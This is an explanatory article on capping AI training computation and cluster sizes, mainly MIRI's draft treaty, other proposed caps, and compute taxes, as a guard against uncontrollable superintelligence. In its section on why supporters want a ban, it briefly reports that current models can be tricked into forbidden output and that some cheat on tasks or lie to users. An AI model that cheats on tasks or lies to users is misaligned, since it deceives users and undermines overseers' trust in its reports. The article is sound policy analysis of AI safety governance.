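# Limits on networked computing power as a safety measure for advanced AI

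## Networked computing power and the idea of limiting it

A limit on networked computing power is a rule about how many AI chips anyone may connect to work on one task, or about what the connected chips may do. Some researchers and lawmakers want such limits as a safety measure against AI systems at least as capable as people. Developers make the most capable systems today by running many thousands of specialised chips for months on a single job, and the chips can share that job only if they exchange data at very high speed. Supporters of limits reason that large groups of linked chips are easier to control than methods or data sets, which anyone can copy. A building with 100,000 linked chips costs billions of dollars, draws as much power as a small city and depends on parts that a few companies make.

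"Strong AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. (Philosophers also use the phrase for the claim that a machine can have a mind.) Superintelligence means AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. Writers define these levels differently. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) sets "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of top experts on essentially every cognitive task, which he notes no single human reaches. He also treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a program that is superhuman at chess but has no other skill is far from AGI. Nobody has established how much computing power any of these levels requires, and much of the disagreement about limits stems from that uncertainty.

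### Chips, operations, training and inference

AI chips are high-end data-centre processors for AI work. Most are descended from graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers, and speed in FLOP/s, operations per second. They usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which can do at most 989 trillion FLOP/s on numbers stored in 16 bits. That speed defines the unit "H100-equivalent" used here. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its H100-equivalent on the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so counts in the two units are not exactly comparable.

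A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and post-training is any further training after the first large run. Inference runs the finished network, for instance to answer a question. Training takes far more computation than answering a question does. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 can produce text at the speed of human thought with 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly the rated speed of one to ten H100s. Training GPT-4 took about 2 x 10^25 operations. Aguirre estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds nonstop, a total of that order would take around a billion years.

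Companies use big clusters (sets of AI chips connected closely enough to share one workload) to run models as well as to train them. They run millions of copies of a model at once, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference, or running trained models, makes up 90% of its AI workload. An inspector who finds a hall full of chips can therefore tell what the owner is able to do with them, but still has to find out how the owner is using them.

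### How thousands of chips train one model

Take a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its weights begin as random numbers. The developers place many copies of the model on separate groups of chips, divide the training text into batches, and repeat one cycle a great many times:

1. Each group of chips runs its copy of the model on its own share of the batch and produces predictions.
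2. The group compares the predictions with the real text and works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the error.
3. All the groups send these corrections across the network and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average, so the copies are identical again and the next batch can start.

The third step alone explains much of the demand for fast connections. A model with a trillion weights produces a trillion corrections per cycle, about two terabytes at 16 bits each, and in ordinary training no group can move on until the slowest exchange has finished. The model's size adds to this demand, because the weights alone fill about 25 H100s. Engineers therefore have to split each copy of the model across chips, which must pass intermediate results back and forth during every calculation.

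*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta arranges communication between chips for its Llama 4 models, on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs running in step. Where several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer of the network (tensor parallelism), any delay in the exchange holds up the calculation, so those chips use the fastest links. Where different chips hold different layers and pass results from one to the next (pipeline parallelism), calculation hides part of the delay. Averaging between whole copies of the model (data parallelism) moves the most data, but most of this can happen while the chips are doing other work, so it can use the longest links. Delay still increases with distance. Compared with two chips in the same rack, it is 7 times higher between racks, 15 times higher between zones of one building and 30 times higher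 between buildings. Meta also had to increase the bandwidth of the long links. The network for its earlier Llama 3 models reduced bandwidth between zones by a factor of 7, and the newer one reduces it by a factor of 2.8.

Smaller projects face the same obstacle. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training a model with 70 billion weights on up to 4,096 GPUs of the Swiss supercomputer Alps. The engineers ran into what they call a communication wall, in which large numbers of small messages held up the chips. Even on a purpose-built network, and after they had retuned the model layout, the communication software and the network settings, the largest configuration reached only about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. Researchers are also developing low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips rarely exchange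 data. How far this approach can go is one of the disputed facts on which any limit depends.

### How long a training run takes

One formula ties these quantities together:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips x speed of one chip x utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Waiting for data is one of the main things that lowers it. In the Alps run, each GPU processed about 723 tokens (pieces of text) per second. The common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token puts that at about 304 trillion FLOP/s, or 31% of the rated 989 trillion. Large runs often reach somewhat higher utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption.

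Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run by total computation, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, already quoted this estimate in September 2025. Larger runs have very likely happened since then, because developers often keep such figures secret and Epoch estimates that training computation for leading language models grows about fivefold a year.

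Suppose a developer spreads that total across 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The cluster delivers 100,000 x 989 trillion x 0.4, or about 4 x 10^19 useful operations per second, so the run takes 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days. (This illustrates the formula and does not reconstruct what xAI did.) The same run takes four years with 10,000 chips and about 2,500 years with 16. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored site.

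Training for longer is a poor substitute for using more chips, because training methods and hardware keep improving. A developer who starts a very long run will finish behind a rival who waited, bought better chips and used better methods. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips deliver 1.35 times more performance per dollar each year. It found that the longest run worth doing was 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval from about 6 to 14. Completing 5 x 10^26 operations in nine months takes more than 50,000 H100s at the same utilisation. But the argument assumes a competitor who is free to wait and then buy new chips. A government, or a group cut off from new chips, might accept a slower run.

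Time is becoming a weaker constraint on training at the largest data centers. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest single site could do over 20 GPT-4-scale runs each month by December 2025. At 2 x 10^25 operations per run, that is at least 4 x 10^26 operations a month, enough for a run on the scale of Grok 4's in under six weeks.

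### Three different things to limit

Proposals that look alike can restrict different parts of the formula. A training threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train one model, regardless of how many chips the developer owns or how fast they run. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A ban can use the same kind of threshold.

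A cluster threshold applies to the total capacity of a connected set of chips, measured as the number of chips times their speed. It applies regardless of how the owner uses the chips, so it covers a data center that only serves chatbot users as well as one that trains models. Inspectors can check a cluster's capacity before any training run begins, whereas they must use records to reconstruct how many operations went into training a finished model.

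Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Sastry and colleagues sketch chips that communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group but only very slowly with anything outside it, so the owner can use every chip but cannot combine them into a large training cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips to verify which ones work together and, if a regulator requires it, to cap how many can do so. No one has shown that such mechanisms can stop a determined owner from bypassing them, and Sastry and colleagues call this whole family of ideas "highly speculative".

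### Why computing power attracts regulators

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from the same paper, by Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. They compare the ingredients of AI (computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that computing power scores high on four properties that make regulation workable, while each of the others falls short on at least some of them.

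Large clusters are detectable. The paper's example is a 20,000-chip H100 machine, which needs more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and storage, and data centres for such machines can cover several football fields. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and two users cannot use the same chip time. Neither is true of published algorithms, and the paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas talent has no comparable measure. Finally, few companies supply advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia's share of data-centre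 GPU design was above 90% when the paper appeared.

These properties would matter less if governments could wait and police harmful uses instead, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues think this would not be enough for the gravest risks. A single copy of a finished model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, which are hard to spot among the world's computers, and thieves can steal the weights or developers can publish them. Much of the appeal of a cluster limit is that training is still large enough to detect, and that appeal would shrink if small machines became sufficient for training too.

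The paper acknowledges several weak points. Operators could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images can reveal a building but not which models it holds, so someone would have to report on the workloads, which would reduce privacy. Better algorithms lower the computation that a given ability requires, and some narrow but dangerous models never needed much. The paper prescribes no particular policy, and its authors disagree about which of their examples would be desirable at all. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues. But a limit on clusters as such would affect many owners who train nothing near the frontier. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, even when the five best-resourced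 developers are counted together.

### From forum posts to draft rules

Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang as among the first to highlight the role of computing power in AI governance, in 2018. The idea of a hard physical limit developed in more informal settings. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post from about 2023, starts with an analogy to nuclear engineering, where specialists know how much uranium can safely be kept together, and looks for a similar limit for computers. The post rates a Commodore 64 home computer as almost certainly safe and a top-ten supercomputer as almost certainly dangerous, leaving a more than trillionfold range of speeds between them. It rates IBM's Watson, an 80-trillion-FLOP/s machine from 2011, as "probably dangerous".

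These are guesses, based partly on rough estimates of the brain's computing speed, and they have awkward implications. A single gaming card of the time came close to Watson's speed, and the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft are about 200 times as fast as Watson, ignoring differences in number format. The post's more durable point is that people can link small computers into a large one, so a limit on individual machines has to be well below the level considered dangerous. The author thinks it should be lower by a factor of at least a thousand, and endorses, as a first step, the 2023 call by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky to shut down all large GPU clusters and then keep lowering the permitted size.

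Others asked that year for two fixed limits, an indefinite cap on the operations used to train any one network and a cap on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre's 2025 essay calls for both, enforced through law and security features in the chips. The idea has since entered mainstream policy discussion. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on developers' inputs and methods, such as limits on computing power, as the most representative case for slowing AI so far.

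Supporters and critics hold four positions. MIRI would forbid large clusters outside declared and monitored sites, under an international agreement. Others would make large-scale development expensive instead of illegal. Aguirre, for example, proposes strict liability alongside his caps, so that developers of the most dangerous systems pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let companies keep their clusters but have auditors verify how they use them, and would limit research on new capabilities to a set share of computing power, 15% in their main example. Opponents reject limits on computing power because they expect them to intrude on the privacy and freedom of many legitimate users without reliably identifying dangerous work.

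## The case for banning large clusters outside monitored sites

Supporters of a ban believe that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that a single failure could kill everyone. They would stop the largest training runs worldwide and allow sizeable groups of AI chips only where inspectors can enter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is a draft treaty based on this view, with fifteen articles and commentary intended as a starting point for governments. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models, but nobody could use the chips to make much more capable ones.

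### Why supporters want a ban

Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour by hand, and engineers cannot tell from its weights what it will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point to signs that developers do not fully control even today's models. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The researchers expect harder problems with more capable systems, at a stage when people could no longer recover from a failure and try again.

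Their case does not require disaster to be certain. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that governments already strictly regulate the nuclear industry to guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

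Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting training computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they think that testing it afterwards may be too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how developers train it, which is more intrusive. A model that can do AI research could also weaken any limit on hardware by finding training methods that need fewer chips.

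Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but states can measure it, and a number leaves less room for dispute than a phrase like "dangerous AI". Arms control offers precedents for numerical limits. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's training limit is likewise well below the computing power companies already use to train models.

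Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a low limit on cluster size on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a few people will struggle to make progress on interesting projects if the limit is too low, but everyone will die if it is too high. They conclude that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

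Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who expects AI abilities to grow gradually enough to give warning, will give more weight to the lost projects in this comparison. The argument also sets no lower bound on the chip limit, since it favours a limit of four chips over eight and one over four. In practice, MIRI's number depends just as much on what inspectors could realistically enforce.

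Supporters want the ban to be global because a country that stops alone gains little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They also see a risk in delaying the ban, because chips keep spreading and governments may start building secret facilities.

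### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under the main threshold, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art when the threshold was chosen in August 2025, took three times as much. The ban would cover every process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning on new examples and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers would have to count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format they use, whichever gives the higher total, so they could not lower the count by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

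The draft caps post-training at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP, and treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using those models, so they try to prevent large modifications instead. The limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might try to split a large modification into several smaller ones. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would still need approval.

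Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal under supervision. Before starting, the developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to all the data and estimate the total number of operations. Both the American and Chinese on-site inspectors must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an official list. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model during training, and the agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

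The technical body could also grant exceptions, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by the body's director. An exempt project could exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, or could expect approval for a run in the monitored range. These exceptions would spare specialised systems that need a lot of computation but are far from general intelligence. They would also give officials wide discretion, because the draft contains no test for what counts as safe.

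Enforcement could go as far as military force. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence, members would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans where time allowed. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The same rules would apply to countries that never signed. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before it left.

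### What counts as a large cluster

A limit on training runs is hard to enforce if anyone can assemble the machines for one in private. The draft therefore adds a cluster threshold, and it does so through the definition of a "covered chip cluster". This is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either speed or memory, provided that the chips meet at least one of three conditions:

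- they are in the same physical location;
- the total bandwidth between separate machines is greater than 25 gigabits per second;
- their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

The limit on speed is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. To compare chips that use different number formats, the draft multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 therefore scores about the same at 16 bits as at 8 bits, where it runs twice as fast.

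The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and is meant to hinder illicit training across many small sites. For some newer chips, it is the stricter of the two limits. Nvidia's H200 has the same speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could have at most nine without supervision.

Scher and colleagues chose the 25-gigabit figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users should not cross it by accident. But the condition about location applies even to chips that are not connected. They give the example of three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Read literally, the definition would also cover two university laboratories that each own 12 H100s, work on unrelated projects and happen to share a building. The definition is deliberately this broad because an owner could otherwise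 keep the chips unplugged until the inspectors had left.

Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check that the chips were running only permitted work, and owners would have to switch off any chips for which inspectors could not be sure.

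The rule would spare hobbyists but affect many universities and ordinary companies, including those that use their chips only to run existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

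### How the two limits fit together

The cluster threshold is meant to make a forbidden training run too slow to be worth attempting in secret. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator uses 8-bit numbers and achieves 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s, each rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, would deliver about 1.6 x 10^16 useful operations per second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The table applies the same assumptions to other cluster sizes.

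| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The limits work best against the largest training runs. Someone with 16 chips would need two years of uninterrupted computing to train a model that was already behind the frontier in 2025, or five years with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The proposal leaves room for people to cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP with undeclared chips, because models of that size have so far looked harmless.

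The cluster threshold is less effective against post-training. An owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could start from a powerful model that anyone can download and reach the 10^23 limit in ten or eleven weeks. That run would be illegal, but the threshold would do little to prevent it, and the authorities would have to learn of it in some other way.

The bottom row of the table shows why the draft also needs inspectors inside the large sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could break the training ban in an afternoon. Once chips are in declared buildings, governments know where the danger is, but they are protected only if someone can see what the chips are doing and stop them quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise this as a risk of keeping the chips. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher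 and colleagues reject that option because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

The permission to run existing models rests on a judgement that may not last. As of August 2025, the authors thought it was not obvious that any existing model could speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by doing research. Companies have released far more capable models since then. By the authors' reasoning, a later agreement would need tighter control over how people run models, which they warn could become much more expensive or even impossible.

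### Who could change the numbers

The authors call their figures best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. Once the agreement was in force, its technical body would test the models that developers trained under supervision and propose changes if smaller runs began producing dangerous abilities. The body's director could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research if delay would create a security risk. Such a change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

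That council would start with only two members, the United States and China. It could admit others, but every decision would require consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the council could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this structure because it reflects which countries lead in AI, and they want few countries making decisions so that the rules can change quickly.

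The consensus rule makes the limits hard to relax under political pressure, which the authors count as an advantage, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If the director halved the permitted cluster size in an emergency, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval for a month. This could be a serious weakness, because the authors expect that the limits may have to fall as training methods improve.

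Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. It appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and gives the council 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected by region. Most decisions need a simple majority, so no single country can block a lower limit. Supervised training is also easier to start, because a developer who hears nothing from the agency for 30 days may go ahead. The agreement by Scher and colleagues requires written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a delay by either government stops the project. The book's version also defines a covered cluster by its speed alone, with no memory limit.

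### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster size by the same factor each year, until the limit covered ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

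The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the computation limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which they would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could carry out and members could not fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

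*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a limit on computing power would be enough by itself to slow algorithmic research, even though researchers need chips for their experiments.

The paper catalogues past innovations and calculates how many researchers could still have discovered under various caps on computation. If past trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs significant computation will take about 10^24 operations in total, on hardware equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s. That is far more hardware than MIRI would leave unmonitored, but it would be available inside declared sites, and MIRI's training limit applies to each run, not to a whole research project. A ban on large runs would probably slow the search for better algorithms without ending it, which supports MIRI's view that a separate rule is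 necessary.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. To enforce such a rule, governments could interview these people, track where they work and reward them for staying in permitted fields, much as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Scher and colleagues also cite American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has restricted certain information from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they admit that a few researchers pursuing a new approach on common hardware could be hard to detect.

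### Other numbers for a hard limit

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit that would make it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the price of nine at $270,000 or more. They offer eight as an example of a clearly safe number, not as the result of a calculation. A note to the treaty draft on the book's website acknowledges that 16 is twice the book's figure and calls it likely to be safe "for some time yet". The difference is small in practice, because halving the cluster lengthens the time to 10^24 operations from two years to four, and Scher and colleagues say their own limit might eventually have to drop to eight.

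An earlier proposal relies on training thresholds alone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Governments would review the ban at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less computation over time. The treaty would also forbid human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need. But it leaves gaps that MIRI's later draft fills. States must report "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the treaty does not define "large". It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so it is unclear how to count operations in the shorter formats that developers now prefer.

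The companion paper *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds an exemption that is not in the treaty. It proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to exceed the cap. Its scientists would study how to control advanced AI without having to race competitors, and they would build powerful systems only once they and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety.

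People who support a cap can still object to exempting an international laboratory from it. The reason for a cap is that nobody, including such a laboratory, knows how to build systems above it safely. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is harmless, other countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if crossing it might be fatal, the laboratory should not cross it either. Governments are also more likely to accept a rule that binds everyone than one that reserves a dangerous technology for a chosen group.

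Miotti has a partial answer, since a single laboratory would be free of the commercial race that pushes companies to hurry. But he writes that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe, so the consortium would begin without the evidence it is supposed to require. Scher and colleagues put a joint project much later. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, together with a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI.

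Anthony Aguirre's caps are far higher. He gives as examples 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one, with registration of models above 10^25 FLOP. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, which would take developers back to models smaller than GPT-4. It is only twice the estimated total for Grok 4. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would have reached Aguirre's cap about five months after Grok 4's, so it would have stopped developers close to where they were in 2025.

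Aguirre's cap on running speed has no counterpart in MIRI's draft. He wants to prevent AI from operating too fast for people to supervise, as well as from becoming too powerful. His limit equals the combined rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. By his estimate of what a model like GPT-4 needs, the cap would still let such a model run at 10,000 to 100,000 times the speed of human thought. It would restrict much larger models more, because they need more computation per word.

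In Chapter 8 of his essay, Aguirre separates developments that governments must prohibit from those they can manage. He would prohibit a runaway process leading to superintelligence, and he wants the definitions for prohibited developments to be as crisp as possible. He says general AI systems like those that already exist need institutions that can deal with grey areas. MIRI's authors would impose a prohibition much earlier because they do not trust anyone to recognise the dangerous stage before a developer reaches it.

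### The costs MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that under their plan the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. The authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about doing it. The halt might last for decades, because they want time to solve the control problem and to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

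They also concede that governments could abuse the system, which would gather AI hardware in fewer places, put training under official supervision and track researchers. They argue that the current path is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. To limit abuse, they would rely on narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. To others, the plan creates new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come.

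The authors also acknowledge doubts about whether the plan would work. The agreement assumes that training better AI will continue to require large amounts of computation. They see early signs of change in models that improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, and they warn that a new approach to AI might need far fewer chips. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they expect its chances of success to fall the longer governments wait.

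The most immediate obstacle is political. The authors judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they sketch a slower route that begins with modest steps. The two governments would first track chips at home and promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then notify each other of major training runs and jointly test inspection methods, and only after that negotiate the ban.

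## The case for making large clusters costly

A milder policy than MIRI's ban would leave large clusters legal but make their owners pay for the risks they create. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it. A tax equal to the damage, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, gives the owner a reason to cut back. Similarly, an AI developer keeps the profit from a stronger model but shares the danger with everyone else. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk from AI as an externality, including loss of control and the use of AI to develop bioweapons.

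A company knows better than any official what its next training run is worth, and a price lets it drop marginal projects and pay for valuable ones. A university laboratory with 20 chips would get a small bill, whereas under MIRI's draft it would have to put its chips in a monitored site. Faivre and Cen add that tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while many other laws need a supermajority.

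### Taxes for safety and taxes for other purposes

Most current proposals to tax AI computing have little to do with preventing catastrophe. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, wants to tax AI companies and give the money directly to ordinary people, PYMNTS reports. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models to protect tax revenue and living standards, and distinguishes these economic risks from the dangers of AI capabilities. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, favours a compute tax to slow automation. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation will create jobs and that governments should instead focus on training and unemployment insurance.

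A safety tax on computing could succeed completely without raising any money, unlike a revenue tax, which works best if people keep doing what it taxes. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) makes the main economic objection, which is that computing is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it raises the price of everything that depends on it. He cites a standard result in economics that governments should keep production efficient and tax what people consume. This is a strong argument against using a compute tax to fund welfare payments. It is weaker against a tax meant to discourage dangerous training runs, though a safety tax that covered every chip would still burden drug researchers.

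Albrecht also doubts arguments from externalities in general, because anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or deadly. Computing may endanger outsiders, but it may also benefit them, for instance by making later chips cheaper, and those benefits would justify a subsidy by the same logic. Justifying a safety tax therefore requires an estimate of the danger, and the estimates differ enormously.

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to compensate the people it harms, and to fund regulators. They conclude that such taxes deserve serious attention alongside other rules. They think the case is strongest for narrow taxes aimed at specific harms, but they do not recommend a particular one. For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits. That would take money from the companies best placed to create the risk, but it would tax a harmless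 product and a dangerous one equally if both earned the same profit. They are wary of tying the tax to training computation, because companies would reorganise their work to stay below any cutoff.

### Taxing chips and taxing their use

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish a tax on owning computing hardware from a tax on using AI. The first applies to a stock of capital, like a tax on factory machines, and the second to a flow of services, such as the text a chatbot produces. They would tax use only by final consumers, so that the tax does not build up as businesses along the supply chain buy from one another.

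Their preference depends on how far automation has gone. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, they favour taxes on consumption and treat compute taxes as a fallback, because taxing hardware discourages investment. If AI systems later produced most of the economy's output and reinvested it without any person consuming it, governments would have to tax the machines' capital directly. For the present, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the article.)

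But they study taxes as a source of revenue and explicitly leave out taxes meant to reduce existential risk. Ranking the taxes by safety would almost reverse the order. A tax on consumer chatbots would not cover training. A tax on chips would, and inspectors can count chips, but the owner would pay the same for an idle chip as for a busy one, so once he had paid, the tax would give him no further reason to avoid a large training run. A charge per hour of chip use would apply to training, internal research and service to customers.

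None of these taxes discourages clusters in particular. Ten thousand offices with ten chips each would together pay as much as one data center with 100,000. To discourage clusters, the tax rate would have to depend on how many chips are connected, so the tax authority would need a definition of a cluster much like the one in MIRI's draft.

### What a dollar an hour would do

At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.4 x 10^18 useful operations an hour. A training run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, therefore takes about 350 million H100-hours, and a tax of $1 per H100-hour would add about $350 million to its cost.

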